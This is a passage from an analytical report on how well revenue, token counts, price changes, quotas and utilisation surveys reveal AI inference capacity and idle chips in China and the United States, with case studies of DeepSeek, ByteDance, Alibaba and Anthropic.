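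Text brings in much less than 0.23 yuan per million tokens. Language models accounted for 47% of the market's revenue, and Volcano Engine had only 10.2% of that revenue, or about 510 million yuan. 钛媒体 calculates that about 89% of Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue came from video and other kinds of models. Language models therefore earned ByteDance about 0.024 yuan for every million tokens that Doubao processed, a fiftieth of the price of cached input.

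Estimating ByteDance's chips from this revenue gives only about an eighth of the number estimated from token volume, because the revenue doesn't reflect chips that serve free and internal users. 钛媒体 notes press reports of a gross margin above 55% for Volcano Engine's MaaS business. That leaves a cost of at most 2.2 billion yuan for the half-year, or about $310 million, which would rent 36,000 H100e at $2 an hour. At DeepSeek's processing rate, Doubao's average volume over the same months would require about 275,000 H800s.

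Revenue can also grow faster than token volume. China's MaaS revenue was 9.9 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but its token volume was only 5.3 times as high, so using revenue as a proxy for volume would have overstated growth by a factor of about 1.9. Average revenue rose from about 2.0 to 3.7 yuan per million tokens, mostly because of video, according to 钛媒体. Video made up 32.7% of revenue but only an estimated 2.6% to 4.3% of tokens, based on Seedance's list prices. All other tokens brought in an average of about 2.6 yuan per million.

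### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba ranks behind Volcano Engine in MaaS, with 25.2% of the market, or about 2.7 billion yuan in the half-year. But it is far ahead in language models alone, with 46.6% of revenue. Both companies correctly announced that they were first, Volcano Engine in MaaS overall and Alibaba in language models.

MaaS is a small part of Alibaba's AI business. Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products was 8.97 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and 12.38 billion in the second, about eight times its MaaS revenue. Much of this revenue comes from computing power, so it is a better gauge of chip capacity than Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue, although the two companies' totals aren't comparable.

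Rental revenue converts into chips more directly than token sales do. The rental price already includes the supplier's profit, so an analyst can divide revenue by price without estimating a margin. If all of Alibaba's AI revenue other than MaaS came from renting out chips at $2 per H100e-hour, its customers would have been renting about 310,000 H100e. The true number is lower to the extent that this revenue includes software and other services, and higher if Chinese rental prices are below $2. The estimate excludes the chips that Alibaba uses itself.

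Tencent's published growth figures don't help with this calculation. 钛媒体's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？* reports that Tencent's enterprise services revenue rose 20% in the first quarter of 2026, and that management credited AI customers' demand for both AI chips and ordinary processors. Without a separate figure for the AI part, an analyst can't tell whether it represents a few thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The same article reports that AI products passed 30% of Alibaba Cloud's revenue from outside customers for the first time that quarter, and that Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips rose 184%. Baidu's growth rate is also hard to use without the starting amount.

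### When revenue is the better gauge

Revenue is a better gauge of capacity than a token count for a company like Anthropic, which sells most of its inference and publishes what it spends on compute. Prices at least partly reflect how much work each token takes, while token totals do not. Revenue figures also get more scrutiny, though less than people sometimes assume. Anthropic's third-quarter statements are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and Volcano Engine's targets and margin come from press reports.

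Price cuts weaken the link between revenue and the amount of inference performed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, so the error from using revenue as a gauge is small over three months, but it could be much larger over several years.

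Revenue is a much worse gauge for comparing countries. China's whole MaaS market was worth about $1.5 billion in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion. Chip counts don't support the conclusion that Anthropic had ten times China's inference capacity. Chinese companies charge less, give away far more inference than they sell, and often run models on their own servers, which generates no MaaS revenue. Anthropic's revenue also comes from customers around the world, so it doesn't measure American use.

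Token volumes are a better starting point than revenue for ByteDance and for Google's consumer products because revenue doesn't capture free use, though it is uncertain how many tokens a chip can process. Spending on compute would be a better gauge than either because it covers chips that serve free users, train models or sit idle. Anthropic's accounts show that a company can publish this spending without revealing the size of its models.

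## Do price wars reveal spare capacity, and price rises a shortage?

China's AI price war of 2024 shows almost nothing about spare capacity. There was a real shortage when prices rose in 2026, but quotas and sold-out plans are better evidence of it than the prices. The case for inferring capacity from prices is that a company with idle chips has a good reason to cut prices. It has already paid for the chips, so any sale that covers the extra electricity adds to profit. Once all its chips are busy, it can't serve more customers however little it charges, so it does better to raise prices or limit use.

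### Other reasons for changing prices

Companies also change prices for reasons that have little to do with how busy their chips are. The table lists the main explanations and the evidence that would support each.

| Change | Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Idle chips | Discounts mainly at quiet hours, and no quotas |
| Cut | Cheaper inference | Cuts at all hours, including by independent hosts of the same open model |
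| Cut | A smaller model | A low price for the new model while the old one costs the same as before |
| Cut | Subsidy to gain customers | Falling margins and short-term offers, sometimes alongside quotas |
| Rise | Too few chips | Higher prices at busy hours, quotas, sold-out plans and dearer chip rental |
| Rise | A larger model | A high price for the new model while the old one costs the same as before |
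| Rise | Agents with long inputs | Limits on flat-fee subscriptions, or a switch to charging by use |
| Rise | Dearer hardware | Rises at all hours that follow the cost of memory and chips |
| Rise | Investor pressure | Rises at all hours by a loss-making company that still accepts every customer |

Even a company short of chips can cut its prices. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a reprint of a July cover story by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, explains that higher prices ration scarce computing power and protect margins, while lower prices encourage use, lock in customers and build market share. A company that cares most about market share may cut prices and then limit use in some other way.

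The same article shows why a subscription might become more expensive without any shortage. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, said that a typical exchange with a reasoning model used to take about 10,000 tokens, but that the average in 2026 was above 50,000. A monthly fee that covers the same number of exchanges now has to pay for five times as many tokens.

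### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek set off the price war in early May 2024, when it offered its new V2 model for about 1 yuan per million input tokens. In mid-May ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan, which it described as 99.3% below the industry norm. Within a week Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model by 97%, to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its lighter models free. Tan Dai of Volcano Engine attributed ByteDance's price to better engineering and said that selling to businesses at a loss couldn't last. Fortune (2024) put more weight on competition. Chinese companies often discount heavily to take customers from each other, and Alibaba, Tencent and JD were already doing so in cloud computing. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation mattered more without knowing the companies' margins.

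Neither explanation requires idle chips, and the price war wouldn't have needed many. Doubao was processing only 120 billion tokens a day that month. At DeepSeek's production rate of early 2025, that would take about 280 H800s, and even at a tenth of that rate, fewer than 3,000. At the new input price, the whole day's volume would have sold for 96,000 yuan, so ByteDance could have given the service away at little cost.

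Other Chinese companies were short of chips at the time. In June, Fortune (2024) cited a report by The Information that Chinese technology firms were rationing their AI services. The video platform Kuaishou limited the number of people who could test its video generator, Kling, to avoid running out of computing capacity. Low text prices were compatible with this shortage because text and video models are different products, but an analyst who inferred from those prices that China had chips to spare would have missed it.

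### DeepSeek's cheap hours

DeepSeek changed its prices twice in February 2025. On 9 February it raised the output price of its V3 model from 2 yuan per million tokens to 8. The rise ended a 45-day launch promotion, according to TechNode (2025), so it isn't evidence of a shortage.

The other change is much more informative. From 26 February, DeepSeek cut its prices between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time by three-quarters for its R1 model and by half for V3. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) reports that the company wanted to reduce spikes in demand while users and developers were rushing to its models. DeepSeek evidently had too little capacity at busy times and some to spare at night.

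The size of such a discount doesn't show how much capacity is idle. V3 normally cost half as much as R1, so the two discounts brought both models to the same night-time price. techpartner.news' *DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* points out that night in Beijing is daytime elsewhere. The cheap hours covered most of the working day in California, though they began in the late afternoon in London. American developers could therefore have filled some of the idle time on DeepSeek's chips.

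DeepSeek's prices fell and then rose again in 2026. The table shows the prices of its V4-Pro model in yuan per million tokens. The last column shows the cost of 1,000 coding requests, each with 25,000 input tokens (80% of them cached) and 1,000 output tokens.

| V4-Pro price | Cached input | Other input | Output | 1,000 coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list price, spring 2026 | 0.10 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 86 yuan |
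| Permanent price from 1 June | 0.025 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 yuan |
| Peak price planned in June | 0.05 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 43 yuan |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 39 yuan |
| From 17 August, peak | 0.30 | 9.0 | 27.0 | 78 yuan |

The first three rows come from 蓝鲸财经's *多位DeepSeek API用户确认已收到调价邮件* (2026) and the August prices from 快科技's *DeepSeek-V4系列今日起价格上涨* (2026).

The size of the reported increase depends largely on the starting price. 钟 (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4系列正式商用，峰谷分级定价今日生效、高峰时段价格翻倍*, calculated that peak-hour prices had risen from their June level by about 1,100% for cached input and 350% for output. But the coding requests cost less in August, even at peak, than they would have at the original list price. DeepSeek charged that price only briefly, because it introduced a 75% discount soon after the model's April launch and made it permanent in May.

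The August rise in the output price has two parts:

$$\frac{27}{6} = \frac{13.5}{6} \times \frac{27}{13.5} = 2.25 \times 2$$

The factor of 2.25 applies at all hours, so it could reflect almost any of the explanations in the first table. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) notes that DeepSeek was raising a large amount of money and preparing to go public, which makes investor pressure plausible. DeepSeek had also finished testing the model and released an improved version.

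The price is 2 times as high in busy hours as in quiet ones. Neither investors' desire for higher prices nor the size of the model changes with the time of day, so this difference is probably due to load. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably".

DeepSeek's peak hours are also a clue to whose requests take up most of its capacity. They run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, which 第一财经's *DeepSeek即将实行峰谷定价引热议* (2026) describes as nearly the whole working day of Chinese developers and businesses. *DeepSeek peak/off-peak price clock*, a page on a personal website, adds that weekends are off-peak. Peak hours therefore make up only 35 of the week's 168 hours and exclude lunchtime and evenings. That pattern fits office work much better than casual chat. Chinese companies whose customers mostly use free apps may well have different peak hours.

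### China's average price in 2026

The best-known sign of the reversal is a national average price from CAICT, the government research institute that also published the 500 trillion token estimate. The Paper's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026) reports that the "normalised" price of Chinese models, which converts companies' different ways of charging to a single basis, rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. The normalised price of typical foreign models released in 2026 was about 117.8 yuan.

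The article doesn't give the unit for these prices, but it must be a million tokens. With three input tokens for each output token and no caching, Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 12 yuan per million tokens and DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs 13.5 yuan at peak. If the average were per thousand tokens, it would be more than a hundred times the output price of China's expensive models. The foreign average also looks right for a mix of input and output, since Anthropic charges $50, or about 340 yuan, per million output tokens for Fable 5.

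These are apparently list prices, and customers pay much less on average. China's MaaS market brought in only about 3.7 yuan per million tokens in the first half of 2026.

New models account for some of the increase. In *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？*, 郭 (2026) found that flagship models had become much more expensive, while small models and basic open ones had not. If CAICT gives every model equal weight, a single launch can move the average price a lot. Adding one model at 40 yuan to four at 6.8 yuan would raise the average from 6.8 to 13.44 yuan, without any customer paying more for the same model.

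Moonshot charges 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than three times as much as for its predecessor. Fortune (2026) gives the price as $15 and compares it with $50 for Fable 5. Moonshot may have priced K3 high because it needs more chip time, because it is better or because chips were scarce, and we can't tell which from the price alone. An earlier price rise would be better evidence of a shortage. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk, Moonshot raised its API price by 58% in April 2026 when it released Kimi K2.6. K2.6 appears to have the same architecture as K2.5, so size couldn't explain the rise. However, the comment is unsourced, which makes it weak support for the figure, and the reader attributes the rise to agents that use far more computing per task.

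The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is also a poor guide to which country has more idle chips. The average foreign price is nearly nine times the Chinese one. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Token Pricing Defies Price War Fears* quotes a UBS analyst who puts China's computing costs at about half of America's. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's higher margin adds another factor of two relative to Moonshot's prices. Together these differences would explain a factor of four, and larger American models could easily explain the rest.

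According to CAICT, Chinese token volume nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026 while the average price nearly doubled. Higher costs or impatient investors would raise prices, but higher prices would tend to reduce use. For both to rise this much, demand must have grown strongly. It is still unclear whether companies ran out of chips or simply found that customers would pay more.

### Quotas and sold-out plans in China

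The evidence that they ran out is mostly from the spring of 2026. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that a severe shortage was forcing model developers and cloud companies to slow their services, ration access and raise prices. An AI-generated digest of the article lists measures by individual companies:

- Zhipu limited sales of its coding plan in January to 20% of their earlier level.
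- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding plan in April and offered only a premium one, which frequently sold out.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of Doubao over the Spring Festival to save chips.
- ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu imposed periodic quotas on heavy users of their cloud services.

Zhipu is a good test of the rival explanations because it had an obvious financial reason to charge more. It lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million, according to Fortune (2026), and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that the price rises were a return to normal commercial value. But a company that only wanted more revenue wouldn't turn away four-fifths of its sales, and Zhipu limited sales before it raised prices in February and March. Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* reports Zhang's statement that API prices rose 83% in the first quarter while usage grew 400%,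 and that demand still exceeded supply. Zhipu probably raised prices both to improve its finances and because it was short of capacity.

Some price rises are also better evidence of a shortage than the national average is. The Wire China reports that Tencent raised prices for some services as much as fourfold, including for its existing model HY2.0 Instruct. The launch of a new, larger model can't explain the increase for an existing one, but the end of a subsidy could.

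Alibaba Cloud raised its prices for renting AI chips by 5% to 34%. Rental prices avoid several of the complications of token prices, because an hour on a chip is the same product whatever model the customer runs and however long the requests are. But they also depend on hardware costs. Caixin (2026) reported that Alibaba cited supply-chain problems and procurement costs as well as demand, and prices for some memory chips had more than doubled since the summer of 2025. TechNode (2026) reported that Alibaba was moving limited computing power from other uses to its token services, which it would have had little need to do if many of its chips had been idle.

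### Discounts during a shortage

DeepSeek cut its prices in April, only days after Caixin's report on the shortage. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount*, describes the cuts, which lowered cached input to 0.025 yuan. Calls to DeepSeek's models rose nearly fourfold at one point afterwards, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek V4正式版要来了，API高峰时段价格翻倍* (2026). DeepSeek may have had spare chips even during an industry shortage. The new model may also have been cheaper to run, or DeepSeek may have wanted market share. About two months later it announced higher prices for busy hours, so any spare daytime capacity didn't last.

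*Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek offered up to 50% off selected token products for the November shopping festival. Yet all three had raised prices or limited use earlier in the year. A UBS analyst quoted by Yicai Global had argued that cutting prices to gain market share makes no sense when supply is short.

But the festival discounts applied to small purchases, mainly by individuals and small businesses. In the most striking sale, a livestream host sold nearly 100,000 monthly plans for Alibaba's Qwen in half an hour. Each plan included 20 million tokens, for a total of about 2 trillion. If the buyers used all of them, serving them for a month would take about 160 H800s at DeepSeek's production rate. A company can spare that many chips for advertising even when nearly all its chips are in use, so the sale isn't evidence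 that the shortage had ended.

### Has the service become slower?

An overloaded service should make users wait longer. CAICT measured an average delay of 1.26 seconds before the first token for Chinese models in August 2026, up from 0.78 seconds in 2025. The delay for typical foreign models was 2.08 seconds and also rising.

However, Chinese models' output speed had doubled, from 38 tokens a second in 2025 to 78. Serving more users on each chip would normally slow everyone's output. The longer delay could come from longer inputs, which take more time to prefill. CAICT attributes it to larger models, longer contexts and more calls. By August, 96% of the models it monitored accepted at least 200,000 tokens, up more than 76 percentage points since the end of 2025.

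These averages therefore don't show whether Chinese chips were overloaded. Comparing the same model on the same request at noon and at night would be much more useful. CAICT probably has the data to do this, since its monitoring platform tests more than 100 models on over 30 platforms at several times each day, according to 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026). CAICT would need to compare results within each platform, because an open model's output speed can differ by nearly a factor of two between hosts.

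### Limits and price cuts in the United States

American companies also limited use in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and gave them incentives to use its models off-peak. Another headline in 每日经济新闻 says that Google restricted Gemini use in June because computing power was tight.

Other Anthropic measures are weaker evidence of a shortage. In April it stopped subscribers to its coding tool, Claude Code, from using their plans with outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. *エージェント化が迫る AI コストの二極化* (新田 and 田邉, 2026) reports that it also planned to charge by use for Claude Fable 5. A flat-fee customer who runs agents all day can cost the company more than the fee even if it has plenty of idle chips. The peak-hour quotas are harder to explain this way, because a company worried only about total costs would have no reason to relax them at night.

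Meanwhile, some American prices fell. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. It attributes both moves to competition from cheaper Chinese models. Luna was OpenAI's cheapest model, so each of its tokens presumably takes little chip time.

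Anthropic's accounts are the clearest evidence that a company can cut prices without having idle chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic charged customers less while paying a premium for extra computing power on short-term deals. The price a company will pay for extra computing power is better evidence of scarcity than the price it charges for tokens.

Longer-term price falls have even less to do with spare capacity. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been, although it was a better model. Cheaper inference and smaller models can explain this even if no chips were idle.

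### Tenfold demand, 3.4-fold supply

Epoch AI predicts that a shortage of inference capacity will raise the price of large models, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. It bases this on Google's token volume and an estimate of the world total, which were both growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity of the world's chips to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expects chips' computing speed to limit growth in serving capacity in the long run, because total memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

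These growth rates alone don't show that demand exceeds supply, because both token figures count only requests that companies had enough capacity to serve. The rates do show that companies had to process about three times as many tokens per unit of capacity each year, by using more of their chips or by reducing the computation each token needs.

Higher utilisation can't fill the gap for long. If a share *u* of capacity is in use at the start and nothing else changes, the number of years until the chips are full is

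$$t = \frac{\ln(1/u)}{\ln(10/3.4)}$$

The chips would be fully used in about seven months if utilisation started at 55%, or in a year and a half if it started at 20%. Smaller models, caching and better software would delay this, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison leaves out efficiency gains and changes in the mix of models.

The best test of Epoch AI's prediction would be a rise in the price of an existing large model, and none of the American price changes above fits that description. The peak-hour quotas suggest that at least one company was short of capacity at busy times, but they don't show a shortage across the United States as a whole.

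### Which signals are most informative

A difference in price between busy and quiet hours is the most informative price signal, because most other explanations for a price apply equally at both times. Such a difference shows that a company has some spare capacity for part of the day.

Quotas and sold-out plans are good evidence of a shortage, especially when they affect customers who pay per token. A company with idle chips normally has no reason to turn those customers away if it makes money on them. Limits on flat-fee subscriptions are weaker evidence, since they may only cap what the heaviest users cost the company. Slower service is useful evidence when someone has tested the same model with the same request over time.

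Changes in list prices are the least informative about capacity, because competition and new models move them so much. They are more useful when they track the rent on an existing chip or the price of a model that hasn't changed.

None of these signals measures the number of chips, and a shortage in one service may partly reflect how a company chose to allocate the chips it has. Over the Spring Festival of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in several departments to free computing power for its AI models, according to Caixin's digest. The company could evidently move chips between jobs when it considered the need urgent. A government might be able to redirect those chips to its own purposes in the same way, even if Alibaba's customer plans were already sold out.

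## How much capacity is idle, and would the figures show it being redirected?

No company or government publishes a reliable figure for idle AI capacity. The evidence consists of a few measurements from inside companies, some Chinese surveys with unclear coverage, and statements by American cloud companies that they have too few chips. This evidence suggests that much of the hardware is unused at any given moment, even where customers are waiting for capacity. A company could probably move a fifth of its serving chips to another job without reducing its reported token volume.

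Capacity for a new job could come from four reserves:

| Reserve | Example | What a daily average token count shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly troughs | Chips that serve office workers during the day | Nothing, because even and uneven traffic can have the same average |
| Headroom for peaks | Chips kept free for sudden bursts of requests | Nothing |
| Chips bought but not yet working | Hardware waiting for installation or power | Nothing |
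| Low-value work that could stop | Free video clips, or staff use to meet a quota | The tokens, but not which of them have little value |

An hourly token count would be much more useful. The gap between the busiest and quietest hours would give a rough minimum for the capacity free at night, as long as the mix of requests stayed similar. Measuring headroom would also require knowing the most the chips could serve, and detecting uninstalled chips would require purchase records.

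### Nights and sudden peaks

DeepSeek has documented the clearest case of a company redirecting inference capacity when demand falls at night. According to *Day 6*, the company's own account of its service in February 2025, it runs inference on all its servers during busy daytime hours and moves some to research and training at night.

This freed an average of about 51 servers over the day, or 18% of the 278 that ran inference at the peak. If every day were like that one, the 410 chips in those servers would supply about 3.6 million chip-hours a year, more than the 2.8 million that DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model. But chips that are free for only part of the night are better suited to experiments than to a training run that lasts for weeks.

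The day's token total would have been the same if DeepSeek had left those chips idle all night. We know about the shift only because the company chose to describe it.

A provider that wants to answer promptly has to keep another reserve of capacity free for short bursts of traffic, and this reserve is harder to use. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a day of requests to a Microsoft service. The busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic, and in one five-minute period the busiest second had 4.2 times the average for that period.

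The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, then replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s running a model with 8 billion parameters. On average, the chips used 18.9% of their computing capacity and 14.3% of their memory. The researchers chose how many chips to use, and fewer chips would have produced higher percentages, so these figures don't measure utilization across a whole fleet.

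### Chips reserved for rarely used models

A cloud that offers hundreds of models needs chips for the unpopular ones too. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.1% of the 779 models in Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 chips. Roughly 5,300 chips were therefore serving 2.3 million of the 167.6 million requests.

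Ordinary sharing doesn't solve the problem, because an answer takes many seconds to generate. If *M* models each receive λ requests a second at random times, and each request takes *T* seconds, the average number of models in use at any moment is

$$M\left(1 - e^{-\lambda T}\right)$$

In Alibaba's example, each model receives a request about every 27 seconds and takes about 17 seconds to answer it, so nearly half the models are in use at any moment, although each has little work. A system that switches models only between requests would still need about one set of chips for every two models.

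The researchers' system, Aegaeon, can interrupt one model's answer to generate part of another's. In their tests, up to seven models shared a chip, and switching between them took less than a second. Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models, which reduced the number of H20s they needed from 1,192 to 213, or by 82%. Average utilisation over 70 hours was 48.1%, compared with 13.3% on the least busy set of chips and 33.9% on the busiest before the change. The researchers did not see the service miss any of its speed targets.

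The 82% saving applies only to those 1,192 chips, not all 30,000. If Alibaba could save the same share of the 5,300 chips reserved for rarely used models, it would free about 4,400, or 15% of the total. The paper doesn't make that estimate, and other models might not share chips as efficiently.

Alibaba freed 979 H20 chips while continuing to serve the same models, so its token volume need not have changed. The gain would look tiny if counted in H100 equivalents, because those chips equal fewer than 150 H100s.

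Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, later said on an earnings call that almost no card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). That could be true even if many of the cards were running far below capacity, because a card reserved for a rarely used model isn't available to anyone else.

### China's little-used computing centres

Other Chinese operators have underused chips. Huxiu reports that by June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. CAICT found that centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. (A card is a single AI chip with its circuit board.) The research institute of the server maker Inspur puts average utilisation at about 30%.

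The 36.8% figure probably doesn't describe the whole country. Supplying 3.8 billion card-hours takes only about 434,000 cards running all year. Official computing power was about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and the number of cards must have been higher, because many of China's chips are weaker than an H100. Even allowing for rapid growth during the year, CAICT seems to have counted less than half of the stock. It may have left out many of the chips that large companies use for their own products.

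The 36.8% utilisation figure is also getting old. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破*, a commentary from the newspaper Economic Daily on the Beijing news site 千龙网, still gave it as the current rate in November 2026. But token volume had grown nearly fourfold in the first half of the year by CAICT's own count, and Yicai reports that China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130.1% over the same period. Utilisation in late 2026 could well be higher.

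Even a correct utilisation figure doesn't show how much extra work the chips could do. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud puts average utilisation at Chinese AI centres below 30%, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). He arrives at this number by multiplying two factors:

$$0.6 \text{ (speed compared with the rating)} \times 0.5 \text{ (load)} = 0.3$$

Only the load factor measures unused capacity, so Huxiu overstates it by concluding that 70% of the computing power is idle. Filling the data centres with work would double their output, from 30% of the rated maximum to 60%. Getting the remaining 40% would require better software and networks, which a government can't obtain by ordering operators to hand over their chips.

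观察者网 distinguishes five meanings of utilisation: whether racks contain equipment, whether the equipment is switched on, how heavily the chips are loaded, how much of their work contributes to training, and whether the capacity earns money. It raises this because of a claim, repeated in a JPMorgan report, that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites MIT Technology Review for a similar 2025 figure, but that figure covers only *new* capacity, so it is not an estimate for all Chinese AI chips.

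The more detailed reports agree on where the idle chips are. Yicai finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser-known Chinese brands are largely idle. Utilisation also varies by size and owner:

| Type of centre | Utilisation, as reported by Yicai |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 cards | 25% to 40% |
| Thousands of cards, leading operators | 60% to 85% |
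| Thousands of cards, most state-owned and western sites | 25% to 45% |

Some centres are idle because nobody there knows how to run them well. The Economic Daily commentary describes a project whose utilisation stayed low until the chip maker's engineers came to tune the system, after which it rose above 80%. Some of this idle capacity could be recovered, but the supply of skilled engineers would limit how quickly.

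The central government has tried to stop local authorities from building more data centres that sit idle. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes a rule that data centres should reach at least 60% utilisation. Cities whose existing data centres run below 50% may not add large new ones. Some western sites were at 20% to 30% utilisation.

### The American shortage

In 2026, American cloud companies told investors that they were short of capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the company's January earnings call that customer demand still exceeded supply. Pichai said on Alphabet's February call that he expected the company to remain short of supply all year. Epoch AI reported that chip rental prices had risen about 30% by May.

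Yicai contrasts China's 36.8% utilisation with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centres, where customers have already leased 95% of the capacity under construction. The two rates measure different things, because a data centre counts as full once tenants have leased the space, no matter how little they use their chips. By that standard, the 1,192 chips in Alibaba's marketplace were also fully occupied.

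The shortage is still good evidence that Americans have fewer unrented chips than China's local centres do. But it shows little about how much leased capacity sits idle at night or is kept as headroom. A customer who rents a thousand chips by the year leaves some of them underused at night, and the cloud company normally can't give them to anyone else.

The United States probably also has the larger reserve of chips that have been sold but are not yet working. Epoch AI's estimates imply that there were between 4 and 8 million H100e of such chips worldwide at the end of 2025, and American companies buy most of the world's supply. Chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and later reduced this to weeks.

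Newly arriving chips can't help in an emergency that lasts a few days, but they make a slower shift easy. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a company's fleet triples in a year at a steady rate, about 24% of the chips it has at the end of any quarter arrived during that quarter. The company could therefore give a new project a fifth of its fleet in three months without taking any chips from its users.

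### What limits redirection

A chip can't change jobs instantly because it has to load the new model into memory and restart the software. Gao and colleagues found that returning a chip from research to serving takes tens of seconds. This delay hardly matters when a chip is reassigned for the whole night, but it is far too long for handling a burst of traffic that lasts a few seconds.

ROSE, the system they built, avoids the delay by keeping two models on the same chip. It uses spare serving capacity for rollouts, the stage of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts tasks so that developers can train it on the results. Rollouts can wait a few seconds when users need the chip. In tests with 16 to 48 training chips and 16 to 64 serving chips, training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems limited to the training chips, and the service met its speed targets for users. But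 the models had only 8 and 32 billion parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs at least seven 80-gigabyte chips for its weights alone, even at 4-bit precision, and leaves much less room for sharing.

Network links matter more for training than for serving. Training and serving clusters may be in different cities, with relatively slow links between them. Copying a model between them took up to 145 seconds in tests, even over a fast connection. A service copies a model only when it switches to a new one, but reinforcement learning needs updated weights after every step. ROSE cut the delay to less than 20 seconds over a slow link by sending only the weights that had changed, usually under 5% of them. Training one large model across many small sites is harder still, because the chips have to exchange far more data.

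A chip's type also determines what it can be used for next. An H20 is good at generating tokens but weak at training. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, says that chips also differ in their software and connections, so enough total capacity may still not meet a customer's needs. This is a serious problem for using the idle Chinese centres, since many have chips from brands with few software tools.

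Location may be less of an obstacle than Chinese commentators suggest. Yicai's regional shares of computing power and estimated demand, applied to its national totals, imply that western China has about 430 exaflops more than it needs, while the east has about 690 too few. Delay is the usual explanation for the unused surplus. Signals from some regions take as long as 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, against a target of 5. That matters for self-driving cars, one of Yicai's examples. But Chinese language models took an average of 1.26 seconds to produce their first token in August 2026, so a chatbot user would hardly notice another tenth of a second. Research and the analysis of stored video can be delayed much longer. The Strategist also mentions a lack of fibre-optic cable and skilled workers in the west, and these look like better explanations.

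Contracts and customers are the main obstacle to redirecting busy chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so a cloud company that took it back would break its agreements. An AI company that redirected chips from its customers would also lose more revenue than the chips cost to rent. If Anthropic used 1.2 million H100e to earn $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, each one brought in about $6.40 an hour, compared with rent of perhaps $2. A company in that position would much rather use idle chips or rent more than turn customers away.

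ByteDance would lose little money at first by restricting its free Doubao app, which earns almost nothing, but it would risk losing users to Alibaba's Qwen. A short interruption might be tolerable, and ByteDance did switch off one Doubao feature over a holiday to save chips, but a restriction lasting months would be much more damaging.

### Companies that have moved chips

DeepSeek's nightly shift and Alibaba's diversion of computing power to Qwen both took place within one company. Microsoft has described a similar choice about new chips. In January 2026, Hood said that Azure, its cloud business, would have grown by more than 40%, rather than 39%, if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. The rest of the chips went to Microsoft's own products and research teams. The effect on revenue growth was too small for any outsider to have worked out the allocation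 from it.

The largest documented transfer of computing capacity was between companies. In the spring of 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e and the annual price for both at up to $15 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, used 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It was therefore renting out about half as much computing power as it had been using a few months earlier.

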